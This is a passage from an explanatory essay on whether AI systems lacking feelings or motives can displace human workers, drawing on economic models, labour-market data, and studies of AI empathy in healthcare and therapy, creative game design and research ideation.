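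Hope is the group closest to desire, since Rigobon includes motivation, grit and commitment in it. A new company probably needs somebody who wants it to succeed. But one determined founder can direct many AI agents, so this need protects the founder's job much better than the jobs of the staff the founder might have hired.

For some products, people want a human to do the work. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, give the example of athletes, whose struggles and achievements spectators pay to see. Chess supports this, since people still follow human champions even though engines play better. Those champions keep their audience because spectators prefer to watch people. An engine that felt pain at losing would still not be a person, and most spectators would probably still prefer the human match.

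### Who would buy the goods?

Some people accept that machines can do the work but argue that their lack of wants will still protect us. *Don't write off human labor yet*, an essay posted on an online forum, sums up the idea in a section title, "Production is for Humans". On this view, people must keep a central place in the economy because machines don't buy meals, films or phones, and companies that replaced everybody would have no customers.

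The argument is right that human wants would remain the reason for producing most things. But wanting a meal creates demand only if you can pay for it, and the money could come from shares in AI companies, rent or government benefits instead of wages. The owners of the machines may want yachts and private hospitals that other machines can build and run. Machines also use electricity and chips, which their operators buy whether or not the machines want anything.

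Companies that foresaw a shortage of customers would still have little reason to keep their workers. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand (2026)* describes this as an externality, meaning a cost that the decision-maker can ignore because it falls on others. Suppose a furniture maker dismisses 100 people. It saves all their wages but loses only the small part they spent on its furniture. If every company reasons this way, they all lose customers, but by then the jobs are gone. The paper notes that new tasks have historically replaced about as much work as automation removed, but gives reasons why they may not keep pace this time. It is a theoretical stress test, so it describes a danger without showing that it has begun.

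Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what would happen to work in the long run under artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, or *compute*. If people put *L* hours into some kind of work and computers put in *Q* units of compute, the amount of work done is:

X = L + Q / α

α is the compute needed to replace one hour of human work. Restrepo calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy cannot keep growing without it, and *supplementary* otherwise. Frey and Osborne used "bottleneck" differently, for things that machines could not do. Energy production and science are probably bottlenecks in Restrepo's sense, whereas hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. As compute grows, machines come to do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them. Some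 supplementary work may remain exclusively human because compute is more valuable elsewhere.

In this economy, nobody earns more than it would cost to replace them with compute. If the compute to reproduce an hour of a lawyer's work costs $12, no client has a reason to pay the lawyer $13. Wages therefore stop rising while the economy keeps growing, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo compares the scale of human and machine computing power. Ten billion brains, each performing 10¹⁸ operations a second (at the high end of current estimates), would together perform 10²⁸. Some estimates of the computing power humanity could eventually build reach 10⁵⁴.

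Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because any group of workers could in principle set up a zone without AGI and live as they did before. He adds that a very small share of a vast economy can still be a good income. But an individual worker's pay can still fall. If algorithms are what limit automation, it drops suddenly when machines learn the last task that only people with that worker's skill could do. Most income would go to the owners of compute, and Restrepo suggests either redistributing it or treating compute as a public resource.

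On the "human touch", he asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI as good as the world's best therapists were available at any hour, or would deny a sick child a better diagnosis because it came from a machine. His doubt seems right about diagnosis, where the patient wants to get well, but is less convincing about sport, where spectators want to watch people compete.

Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would gain. Restrepo compares full automation with none, but we already live with partial automation, and workers might lose in the move from partial to full. They point out that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job, and that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to change how income is shared. They also think the change could be slow, because many tasks cost far more to do with AI than with people. In one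 study they cite, of tasks that computer vision could already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### What AI can do at work

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of AI on ordinary office tasks in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They took more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET that involve text, wrote about 12,000 concrete examples, and had 41 language models complete them. People with experience of the job then rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would probably see it. A score of 7 or more meant the employer could use the answer unedited.

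Across all models and tasks, 60 per cent of answers reached at least that level. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 per cent were better. The acceptance rate was lowest in legal work, at just under 50 per cent. Tasks that took a person ten times as long had an acceptance rate only about 7 percentage points lower. The leading models' success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from around 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues calculate that it could reach 88 to 97 per cent for most such tasks by 2030, but call this an upper bound because it assumes that progress continues at the same pace.

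The raters judged only the answers, so a model's feelings or wants could affect the score only by changing the text. A 60 per cent success rate does not mean that AI can replace 60 per cent of workers, because the sample left out purely physical work and any task on which a language model seemed unlikely to save much time. Somebody also has to find the bad answers. In the invented support company, suppose the AI gets 60 per cent of tickets right but can't tell which ones, and that checking an answer takes a quarter as long as writing it. The average ticket then costs $3.40: $0.80 for the AI, $1 for checking and $1.60 for redoing the failures. The company saves 15 per cent instead of 65 per cent.

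Many predictions about jobs rest on even less direct measures of exposure, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) warn that such measures show what is feasible but ignore the costs, laws and habits that determine whether employers adopt AI. Ravindran and colleagues similarly criticise commentators who jump from "AI can read a CT scan" to the end of radiology. That inference leaves out the radiologist's other tasks and the way a hospital organises them.

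### What AI has done to jobs

The most direct evidence of substitution comes from online freelancing, where clients can switch from a person to a machine within a day. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand on freelancing sites for skills AI easily replaces, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 per cent, while demand for AI-related work rose. But these freelancers are a small part of the workforce, and a company takes much longer to reorganise a department than a client does to cancel an order.

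Among ordinary employees, the young seem to be affected most. American payroll records show that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed occupations. The fall appears in jobs where people use AI mainly to automate work, but not in jobs where it mainly assists the worker. The task-based model predicts this pattern.

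The timing makes the cause hard to establish. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies, which employ many people in exposed jobs, had hired heavily during the pandemic. An analysis of data up to 2025 still found the decline after accounting for anything that affected all of a company's staff equally. This makes interest rates a less likely explanation, but something else that affects junior programmers at many companies, such as a shift to hiring abroad, could still explain the decline. The pattern also differs between countries. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that American companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of 22-to-25-year-olds by 13 per cent, while in Denmark the economic effects were below 1 per cent.

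AI may also reduce pay before it reduces the number of jobs. Frey and Osborne compared generative AI to satellite navigation, which let drivers who did not know a city's streets work for Uber. Uber's arrival lowered drivers' hourly earnings by about 10 per cent without reducing the number of jobs. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found something similar across 321 occupations. In the occupations that used AI most, growth in real wages declined by 6.7 per cent after 2023, but they detected no effect on employment. Averages across whole occupations could easily hide losses among young workers. Edlich and Slok also work for Apollo, an investment firm with its own interest in how AI turns out.

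The reasons companies give for layoffs are a poor guide to how many jobs AI has eliminated. An executive may blame AI for layoffs that resulted from hiring too many people in 2021, or avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. Layoff announcements also omit people who were never hired, such as graduates a company would have hired if it hadn't used AI instead.

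## Do jobs that depend on empathy need a worker who feels?

Empathy comes first on Loaiza and Rigobon's list of capabilities that protect jobs. Nurses, therapists, teachers and complaints staff work with people who are frightened, sad or angry. If they need to feel emotion themselves to do this well, a machine that feels none can't do their jobs.

### Four parts of empathic work

Psychologists use "empathy" to mean several things. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) distinguishes between understanding what another person thinks and feels, sharing the feeling, and being moved to relieve the person's suffering. A slightly different division is more useful for asking what a worker is paid to do.

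Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she is "probably fine" while twisting a tissue. The doctor has to recognise that she is afraid and respond well, perhaps by sitting down and explaining what the scan can and can't show. The doctor may also share some of her fear. The doctor is also answerable for her care, so if the advice is negligent, she can complain, sue, or ask a regulator to withdraw the doctor's licence.

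Of these four, only sharing requires felt emotion by definition. Recognising and responding are capabilities. Being answerable depends on law and institutions, so patients can sue a hospital even though it has no feelings.

Clients differ in how much they want a worker to recognize their feelings, respond to them, share them, and be accountable for the work. Medical patients mostly want correct diagnosis and treatment from someone accountable, although a doctor who doesn't notice a patient's fear may also miss what the patient is too afraid to mention. In therapy the conversation is the treatment, so clients mostly want the therapist to recognize and respond to their feelings, and some also want the therapist to be moved by what they say. A teacher needs to notice that a pupil has given up and find a way to get the pupil working again, and the school must also answer for the children's safety.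 Customers whose parcels have gone missing want a civil reply from a person or system with the authority to refund them, and few would pay extra for an agent who feels sad about their loss.

Patients may care less than doctors think about whether a clinician shares their feelings. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) cite research in which laypeople tended to define a clinician's empathy by the quality of the whole relationship, while physicians put more weight on their own emotional experience.

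### Chatbots against clinicians

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviews 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared chatbots' written answers to real patients' questions with those of doctors, nurses and other health workers. In 13 of the studies, at least one chatbot got significantly higher empathy ratings than the humans. The other two, both in dermatology, favoured the humans.

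Thirteen studies had data that Howcroft and colleagues could pool. They used the *standardised mean difference*, which divides the gap between two average ratings by the spread of the ratings, so that studies with different scales become comparable:

d = (average AI rating − average human rating) / standard deviation

The pooled result was 0.87 in favour of AI (95 per cent confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), or roughly two points on a ten-point scale. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen AI reply has about a 73 per cent chance of being rated above a randomly chosen human one (Φ(0.87/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution).

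Individual results varied widely around the average, from 0.99 in favour of dermatologists to 2.08 in favour of GPT-4 over the officers who answer patients' complaints at a hospital. The studies closest to customer service are the one on complaints and another in which an AI system outscored reception nurses by 0.79. Howcroft and colleagues left out education and commercial customer service, so their results apply to those fields only by analogy.

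The size of the effect is also doubtful. Raters judged only text, which leaves out tone of voice, nods and touch. They were observers rather than the patients who had asked the questions, and most studies measured empathy with a single question written for the study. The one study that used a validated questionnaire found an advantage of only 0.15, though it covered just four patient emails. Only two studies had clinicians answer their own patients with access to their records. One favoured AI by 0.48, and the other, the dermatology study, favoured the doctors by 0.99. The models in the pooled analysis, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also long out of date.

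Some of the gap comes from doctors' lack of time rather than lack of skill. Ruben and colleagues had research assistants score 65 pairs of physician and chatbot replies to questions from an online medical forum, without knowing who had written each one. On a scale from 1 to 3, the physicians' replies scored 2.42 for seeming rushed and the chatbot's scored 1.11. The chatbot's replies also did more to acknowledge the patient's feelings. Doctors might well have written kinder replies with more time, but they rarely have it, and an employer comparing the two would count the chatbot's lack of time pressure as a real advantage.

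Crisis-line volunteers are a harder comparison for AI than doctors, because they are trained to give sympathy and doctors are not hired mainly for theirs. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line to write replies to ten short accounts of good and bad experiences. GPT-4 replied to the same accounts, and 247 people compared the replies. On a five-point scale, they gave the AI replies 4.08 for compassion and the volunteers' replies 3.47. People preferred the AI reply 74 per cent of the time when they didn't know who had written each one, and still preferred it 62 per cent of the time when they were told.

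The volunteers were trained for telephone calls, but the experiment tested their writing. In another comparison, their replies scored no better than those of ordinary people whom the researchers had selected for writing compassionately. A crisis worker also has to keep a caller on the line and judge how much danger they are in, and ratings of written replies can't measure those skills. Still, the experiment shows that a system with no crisis training, and perhaps no feelings, can write replies that strangers find more caring than a trained human's.

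### What changes when people know

These experiments mostly hid the author, whereas a real client usually knows whether the therapist is a person. Ruben and colleagues separated the effect of the words from the effect of the label. They showed 1,454 Americans one patient's question and one reply, and asked them to imagine being the patient. Either a chatbot or a physician had written the reply, and the researchers varied independently which of the two they named as its author. These are the average empathy ratings, out of 5:

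| Actual author | Readers believed a physician wrote it | Readers believed a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Labelling text as a physician's raised its rating by about 0.3 points, while having the chatbot write it raised the rating by about 1 point. The chatbot's text therefore scored higher even when both were labelled correctly. People mark AI down for being AI, but in this setting that penalty was much smaller than the advantage of the chatbot's writing.

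People nevertheless consistently value empathic replies less when they think AI was involved. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people described their own emotional situations and received replies written by AI. Participants who were told that a human had written the replies found them more empathic and supportive than the others did, and had more positive and fewer negative feelings after reading them. Ratings were lower among participants who suspected that the human had used AI. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, some participants would wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than take an immediate one from a chatbot.

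The label mattered mainly for replies that expressed shared emotion and care. This is good evidence that some people value the feeling behind the words, or at least value believing in it. But no human had written the replies labeled "human", so the comfort participants took from them depended on a false belief that somebody felt for them. A dishonest company could profit from that belief without employing anyone, which is one reason to require providers to disclose their use of AI.

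People's empathy ratings also differ from their choices. Wenger and colleagues let people choose repeatedly between a reply from a human and one from AI, then gave them a reply from the source they had picked. The first three studies used imaginary situations. In the fourth, 148 people described six situations from their own lives in which they would have liked some sympathy. Across the four studies, people chose the human between 57 and 62 per cent of the time, yet they rated the AI replies they received as more empathetic and said these made them feel more heard.

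The gap in ratings depended heavily on who wrote the human replies. It was 0.83 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduate assistants wrote them, and 0.18 when crisis responders and other people selected for their skill did. People who never chose AI also never rated it, so the ratings leave out those who disliked the idea most. The human was always a stranger, and a reply from an old friend or a longtime therapist might be rated much higher.

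People can consistently want sympathy from a person and also find a machine's sympathy well put, though Wenger and colleagues call this result a paradox. A child's drawing can mean more to a parent than a better drawing by someone else. It is less clear why people chose the human. They may have wanted a mind that could share their feelings, or they may have distrusted machines, as people often do even when the advice has nothing to do with emotion. Rubin's finding about shared emotion favours the first explanation. A proper test would need a machine that people believed could feel, and neither group of researchers included one.

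### Whether patients get better

Someone can enjoy a conversation and be just as depressed afterwards, so trials that measure symptoms are better evidence of whether therapy works than ratings of kindness are.

Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used it for four weeks and the rest stayed on a waiting list. Among the users, depressive symptoms fell by 51 per cent on average, anxiety by 31 per cent and concerns about eating by 19 per cent, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). All three improved significantly more than on the waiting list. Users also rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as outpatients usually rate their bond with a therapist.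 But a waiting list is a weak comparison, because people on it know they are getting no treatment, and the trial did not test Therabot against human therapists.

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, reports a larger trial that did include human therapists. The trial randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks with a chatbot, 12 weeks of face-to-face group therapy, or a waiting list. On a 21-point anxiety scale, the chatbot group ended 2.17 points below the therapy group and 2.15 points below the waiting list. HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports that 58 per cent of chatbot users who began with clinical anxiety no longer had it, compared with 14 per cent after group therapy and 10 per cent on the waiting list.

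Those two differences, 2.17 and 2.15, are nearly equal, which means that group therapy reduced anxiety no more than waiting did. Shoshani suggests that a weekly group was too little during a long period of national stress, whereas the chatbot was available even at midnight before an exam. The chatbot did no better than group therapy on depression, and neither treatment helped with post-traumatic stress. Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot. The study did not compare the chatbot with a good therapist seeing one client at a time, which is the job people usually have in mind.

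Reviews of many trials report more modest results. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, pooled 14 randomised trials with 6,314 people and found an average benefit of 0.30 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.59. They also estimated that the true effect in a new setting would probably fall between −0.85 and 1.67, a range from serious harm to a very large benefit. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports a benefit of 0.40 for depression but practically none for anxiety, the opposite of what the Israeli trial would suggest.

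According to *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, chatbots that follow fixed rules modestly reduce symptoms of depression, even though a program that picks its next line from a script has hardly anything that could count as even a functional emotion. The evidence for chatbots built on language models is still thin. In a trial, *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*, a chatbot from the British company Limbic worked about as well as digital workbooks over six weeks. Some of the benefit of therapy evidently comes from doing the exercises, which can work without a sympathetic therapist.

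Limbic has since reported a double-blind trial in which its AI scored higher than licensed therapists on a standard scale of skill in cognitive behavioural therapy (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026, *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*). The scale measures how well someone conducts a session, not whether the client recovers. The newsletter Therapist Brief also points out that the paper's lead authors are affiliated with Limbic.

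When therapy chatbots fail badly, it is often because they don't recognize what a message means. HotNews.ro's *Chatboții înlocuiesc terapeuții, deși au puține dovezi științifice în spate*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, describes a test by Nick Haber's group at Stanford. The researchers posed as someone who had just lost a job and asked a mental-health chatbot which New York bridges were higher than 25 metres. The chatbot said it was sorry about the job and gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers. A human who felt the writer's despair would probably have caught the danger, but so would a system that had learned what such questions tend to mean. A machine with strong feelings could still misread the message.

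### From good ratings to lost jobs

Even if AI could respond as well as any therapist, that would not tell us how many therapists would lose work. The choice also depends on price. Let *P* be the extra amount a client would pay to have a human. The client chooses the human if:

P > human's price − AI's price

Suppose a session costs $120 with a human and $5 with AI. A client who would pay $60 extra for a human has a strong preference but will still choose AI, because the human costs $115 more. In the experiments by Wenger and colleagues, both kinds of reply were free, and participants still chose AI about four times in ten.

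Abhigna Yerabati, a 25-year-old in Indiana, told WBUR's *Our mental health in the hands of AI* (2025) that she would see a human therapist if she had unlimited money. Instead she spent 540 hours in about five months talking to a therapist persona she had created in ChatGPT. At an assumed $100 an hour, the same hours with a human therapist would have cost $54,000. She also valued being able to talk at two in the morning, and said she might use both if given the chance.

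Yerabati would never have bought 540 hours of therapy, so her chatbot did not take 540 hours of work from a therapist. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 70 per cent of people with mental disorders get no professional treatment, and Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot trial, argues that there are nowhere near enough providers. As long as AI mostly serves people who would otherwise have nobody, its use can grow greatly without displacing anyone. It starts to replace therapists' work when existing clients cut back. HotNews.ro describes a psychology student in North Carolina who had been seeing a therapist three times a week, started using chatbots between sessions at the therapist's suggestion, and then reduced her sessions.

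Liability protects some workers more firmly than empathy does. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, argue that empathic wording differs from accountable care, and that patients must be able to identify a responsible professional whenever advice calls for clinical judgement. The Professions Cloud's *Will AI Replace Therapists?* (2026) reports that a wave of American state laws now bars AI from providing therapy. These laws protect therapists whether or not they feel anything for their clients.

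But one professional can be responsible for many conversations. In the Therabot trial, roughly 100 people used the chatbot for about six hours each. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as talk of suicide, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, or about once for every 22 hours of use. Someone still has to watch for these problems, but that may take far fewer people than giving the therapy would.

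Another large group of workers is protected from today's chatbots because their jobs require a body. Care workers lift patients out of bed, and primary-school teachers separate fighting children. A robot that could lift patients safely would not need to feel tenderness to do it, though some patients might miss being cared for by someone who does.

There is little sign so far that AI has displaced therapists. The Professions Cloud reports an official US projection that counsellors' jobs will grow by 18 per cent by 2035. In NPR's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback* (2026), Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association says she has not yet seen AI replace any job in mental health care. Providers use it mostly for notes, billing and records. The psychiatrist John Torous adds that clinical tools remain poorly tested and that small practices can't afford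 the staff to run them.

The same report describes a change at the American health provider Kaiser Permanente that should worry anyone who relies on empathy to protect jobs. Licensed clinicians there used to spend 10 to 15 minutes screening each new mental health patient. Unlicensed telephone operators following a script now do much of this work, and some of the rest happens in online visits. One triage team in California shrank from nine clinicians to three. In March 2026, 2,400 Kaiser mental health workers went on strike for a day, partly over these changes. Kaiser says its use of AI does not replace clinical expertise, and that it is evaluating Limbic's software but not yet using it.

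Kaiser didn't need AI to shrink that team. The operators can presumably feel as much as the clinicians can, but Kaiser still gave them a script. Many clinicians fear that software will follow the script next, and following a script doesn't require feeling emotion. Kaiser is both insurer and provider, so it decides who answers the phone. A patient's wish for a human who cares protects a job only if the patient controls the money, or if the organisation that controls it chooses to respect that wish.

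Some buyers of care therefore seem to want a provider who feels emotion, which limits how far AI can displace workers where those buyers can afford to insist on it. Private clients in long-term therapy, for example, may keep paying for a person who is moved by what they say. But AI does not generally need to feel emotion to displace workers. Complaints departments and telephone triage can automate without it because few people use them for shared feeling.

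## Does creative work need a creator with feelings or motives?

Loaiza and Rigobon also list creativity and imagination among the human capabilities that protect jobs. Game designers, novelists and scientists have to come up with things nobody has shown them how to make. Many people think this requires feelings to express or a strong desire to make something, which would limit a machine without either to routine work. Philosophers disagree about whether such a machine could be creative, but an employer may not need to settle that question before using its work.

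### What counts as creative

The philosopher Margaret Boden defined creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), the idea needs to be new only to the person who has it. Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz invented it first.

Boden's definition of creativity doesn't require the creator to feel or want anything. She distinguished three kinds of creativity by how the new idea arises. *Combinatorial* creativity joins familiar ideas, as when somebody first imagined a horse with wings or Niels Bohr compared the atom to the solar system. *Exploratory* creativity finds something new that the existing rules already allow. For example, English grammar permits any number of adjectives before a noun, and Dickens put seven in front of "sinner" to describe Scrooge.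 *Transformational* creativity changes the rules themselves. The composer Schoenberg dropped the rule that a piece must begin and end in the same key, and mathematicians invented new geometries by dropping one of Euclid's axioms.

Other philosophers think the definition leaves something out. Berys Gaut imagines someone who accidentally knocks over some paints in a studio. The paints spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful and original painting. Gaut says this person was not creative, because the painting was pure luck. In *Attributing Creativity*, Paul and Stokes argue more generally that a product is creative only if its maker's agency played a real part in producing it. They say that "creative" is a term of praise, and that we do not praise people for things they aren't responsible for. They add that someone explaining why a Jackson Pollock painting is creative will probably describe how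 Pollock dripped and threw the paint. In a later essay, *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, they accept that AI-generated pictures can be lovely or captivating, but still hold that real creativity expresses agency, which is why people hesitate to call the program creative.

Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, would drop this condition. They observe that its defenders rely mostly on intuitions about how people use the word, and that authors and journalists now write about "creative AI" far more often than before. They admit this is weak evidence, because some of those writers may be denying that AI is creative. Their better argument treats creativity as an ability to produce new, valuable and surprising things. A person's intentions are good evidence of that ability, but not the only possible evidence. On this view, the spilled paint doesn't count as creative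 work because whoever knocked it over could not be expected to do anything like it again.

The agency condition also comes in stronger and weaker forms. Gaut requires a creator to work with a purpose, understand the field, judge when its rules apply and evaluate the work along the way. An AI agent that keeps revising a program until it works arguably meets these requirements, if having a purpose only means having a goal. Stronger versions require the creator to consciously represent and desire its goals, which would exclude any machine that experiences nothing.

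The two sides can still agree about every product. Suppose an AI system designs a concert poster, and two critics both find it new, surprising and good. If only one of them thinks creativity requires agency, they will disagree about whether anyone performed a creative act, but the promoter can use the poster either way. Even Gaut's accidental painting is beautiful and original, and a gallery could sell it. The agency condition protects a designer's job only if customers will pay extra for agency, or if products made without it are worse.

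Motives plainly matter when people create things, though almost any motive seems to be enough. In one experiment, children made less creative drawings when offered a prize, which suggests that people create best when they enjoy the work for its own sake. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gaut cites a study in which students wrote more creative story titles when they could earn money. He also cites the inventor of a human-powered aircraft, who took up the problem because he needed the prize money to pay his debts. A computer program doesn't need a reason to keep working on a hard problem, as people do, because it keeps running until somebody stops it.

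### A market for computer games

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether people design better products than AI, and whether customers will pay extra for a human designer. They ran three studies with 1,025 participants, more than 1,600 computer games and real payments. They preregistered the studies, recording their plans in advance.

In the first study, 296 people each designed three games. They began with a plain black-and-white game, such as a simple version of Tetris or Pong, and had three chances to tell an AI coding agent how to improve it. The agent rewrote the code each time, and the designer tried the result. For the AI's own games, a language model received a single instruction to redesign the same basic game "to be much more creative, engaging, and fun to play". It wrote one paragraph, which went to the same coding agent. AI wrote the code for every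 game, so the study compared people's ideas with a model's. The model was at a disadvantage because it could not play the game or revise its idea.

The participants then became customers. Each stated the most they would pay to play a new game for at least a minute instead of the basic one. A computer drew a random price between zero and one dollar, and the customer paid that price only if it was below their stated maximum. This rule gave customers a reason to be honest, because those who overstated their maximum might have to pay more than the game was worth to them, and those who understated it might miss a bargain. Each human designer received the customer's stated maximum as a bonus.

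On average, customers were willing to pay $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for the human designers' games, a gap of 0.31 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann then recruited 180 people with creative jobs to design games, and 549 new customers to value them. Customers valued the professionals' games more than the amateurs', but still 0.16 standard deviations less than the AI's. They rated the AI's games as more fun, more creative and more polished than either group's. The AI's best games also did as well as or better than the best human ones, even though hundreds of different people designed the human games and a single model designed the AI's.

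Customers did not seem to care who had designed a game. Those who didn't know were willing to pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human games, and those who did know were willing to pay 6.0 cents more, a difference well within chance (p = 0.79). Customers who had not been told could not guess who the designer was. They gave the AI's games a 59 per cent chance of having a human designer and the human games a 58 per cent chance. Knowing that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference. The people in the empathy experiments, by contrast, often chose a human even when they rated the AI's replies more highly. People may care much more about who comforts them than about who designed a one-minute game.

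About 81 per cent of the human designers were at least moderately proud of their games, and 88 per cent at least moderately enjoyed designing them. Before seeing the AI's idea, amateurs expected their own games to earn 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals expected 17 cents more. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the idea. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the AI did better partly because producing ideas took it so little effort. Its instructions to the coding agent averaged 235 words, compared with 89 for the professionals and 60 for the amateurs.

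The researchers told the AI what to aim for, so it did not decide for itself that Tetris needed improving. But the human participants were also given their brief by the researchers, and a designer at a games company works to a brief too. The experiment shows that an employer can supply the aim in one sentence, but not that a machine could decide which products are worth making.

The market was also small and simple. Designing a game took minutes, playing it took about one minute, and no game could cost more than a dollar. All the participants came from one online recruitment site, and only 51 of the 180 professionals worked in video games. Designing a game that people play for a hundred hours probably takes judgements that this experiment could not test. Conlon and Schwardmann expect their results to apply to the creative work that supports many mid-level jobs. They are less sure about star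 musicians and authors, and they think customers might care more about a designer they know.

### When everyone's work looks the same

A game can be new to a player even if it resembles thousands of others. *Creative destruction* measured what customers would pay for one game at a time, so it could not show whether they would tire of AI's ideas after seeing many. Earlier research gives some reason to expect that they would. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that help from AI made people's stories more creative but also more alike. In another set of studies, human essays added two to eight times as much to the overall variety of ideas as GPT-4's essays did.

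Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, which divided story writing into six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a fresh copy of a model handled each stage. Readers rated the AI's stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the human stories 4.35. But the AI's stories were less varied, scoring 0.19 against 0.53 for the human ones on a measure where identical stories would score zero. Two of the AI's stories, written separately from the same prompt, featured a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter.

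The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which is now very old, but newer models show a similar pattern. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, asked people to write short stories and to invent explanations for strange events, such as stars vanishing from the sky one by one. They defined variety as the average difference between two works picked at random. If a share *x* of people use AI, then:

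D(x) = (1 − x)² D₁ + x² D₂ + 2x(1 − x) D₃

D₁ is the average difference between two works by people working alone, D₂ is the average difference between two works made with AI, and D₃ is the average difference between one of each. With invented figures of 1 for D₁ and D₃ and 0.5 for D₂, variety falls by only 2 per cent when a fifth of people use AI, but by 32 per cent when four-fifths do. The first users of a popular tool could easily fail to notice any loss.

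In the experiment, variety fell most when people copied the AI's answer, and much less when the AI suggested ideas and people wrote the final version. Using five models and a range of invented personalities, instead of one model, also reduced the loss in most cases. Much of the sameness therefore seems to come from everyone consulting the same model. A company can reduce it by using several models, without giving any of them feelings.

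Human motives can restore some variety too. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran one trial with 200 people writing stories and another with 400 writing sales pitches for a camera. Some participants earned bonuses for originality and others for technical quality. Among participants with access to AI, those rewarded for originality produced more varied work, although the difference was statistically significant only in the larger trial. They kept using the AI but copied less of its text. Their work was still less varied than that of people who wrote without AI.

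These results leave a role for people who want their work to stand out, but perhaps not for many. When Li and colleagues had a person write only the plan and left the other five stages to AI, the stories were more varied than the AI's own and just as creative. A publisher with a thousand titles might well pay for those plans, but a client who needs one story has less reason to, because the loss of variety mostly affects other people.

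### Choosing which ideas to pursue

Scientists need good ideas, but they also need to recognise a good idea before they spend months on it. That judgement is close to what Sutskever thought emotions provide for people. AI has done worse at it than in the games market, at least when nobody can test an idea quickly.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each spend about 100 hours carrying out an idea for a project on language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24, and the researchers did not know which kind they had. Reviewers who read only the proposals scored the AI's ideas 5.4 out of 10 overall and the human ideas 4.6. Reviewers of the finished projects gave the AI's ideas 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0. With so few projects, the final difference could be due to chance, but the AI's scores clearly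 fell further than the human ideas' scores.

Newer models have not obviously closed this gap. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models access to research published up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals from them, and compared these with human researchers' 2026 papers. The models often found the problems that people went on to study but rarely the methods that people used. Overall, the models' ideas matched the human papers only 18 per cent as well as those papers matched one another. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found a smaller gap with a cruder measure. AI-generated ideas covered 28.5 per cent of the keywords that marked the following year's research frontier, while human papers building on the same work covered 36.5 per cent.

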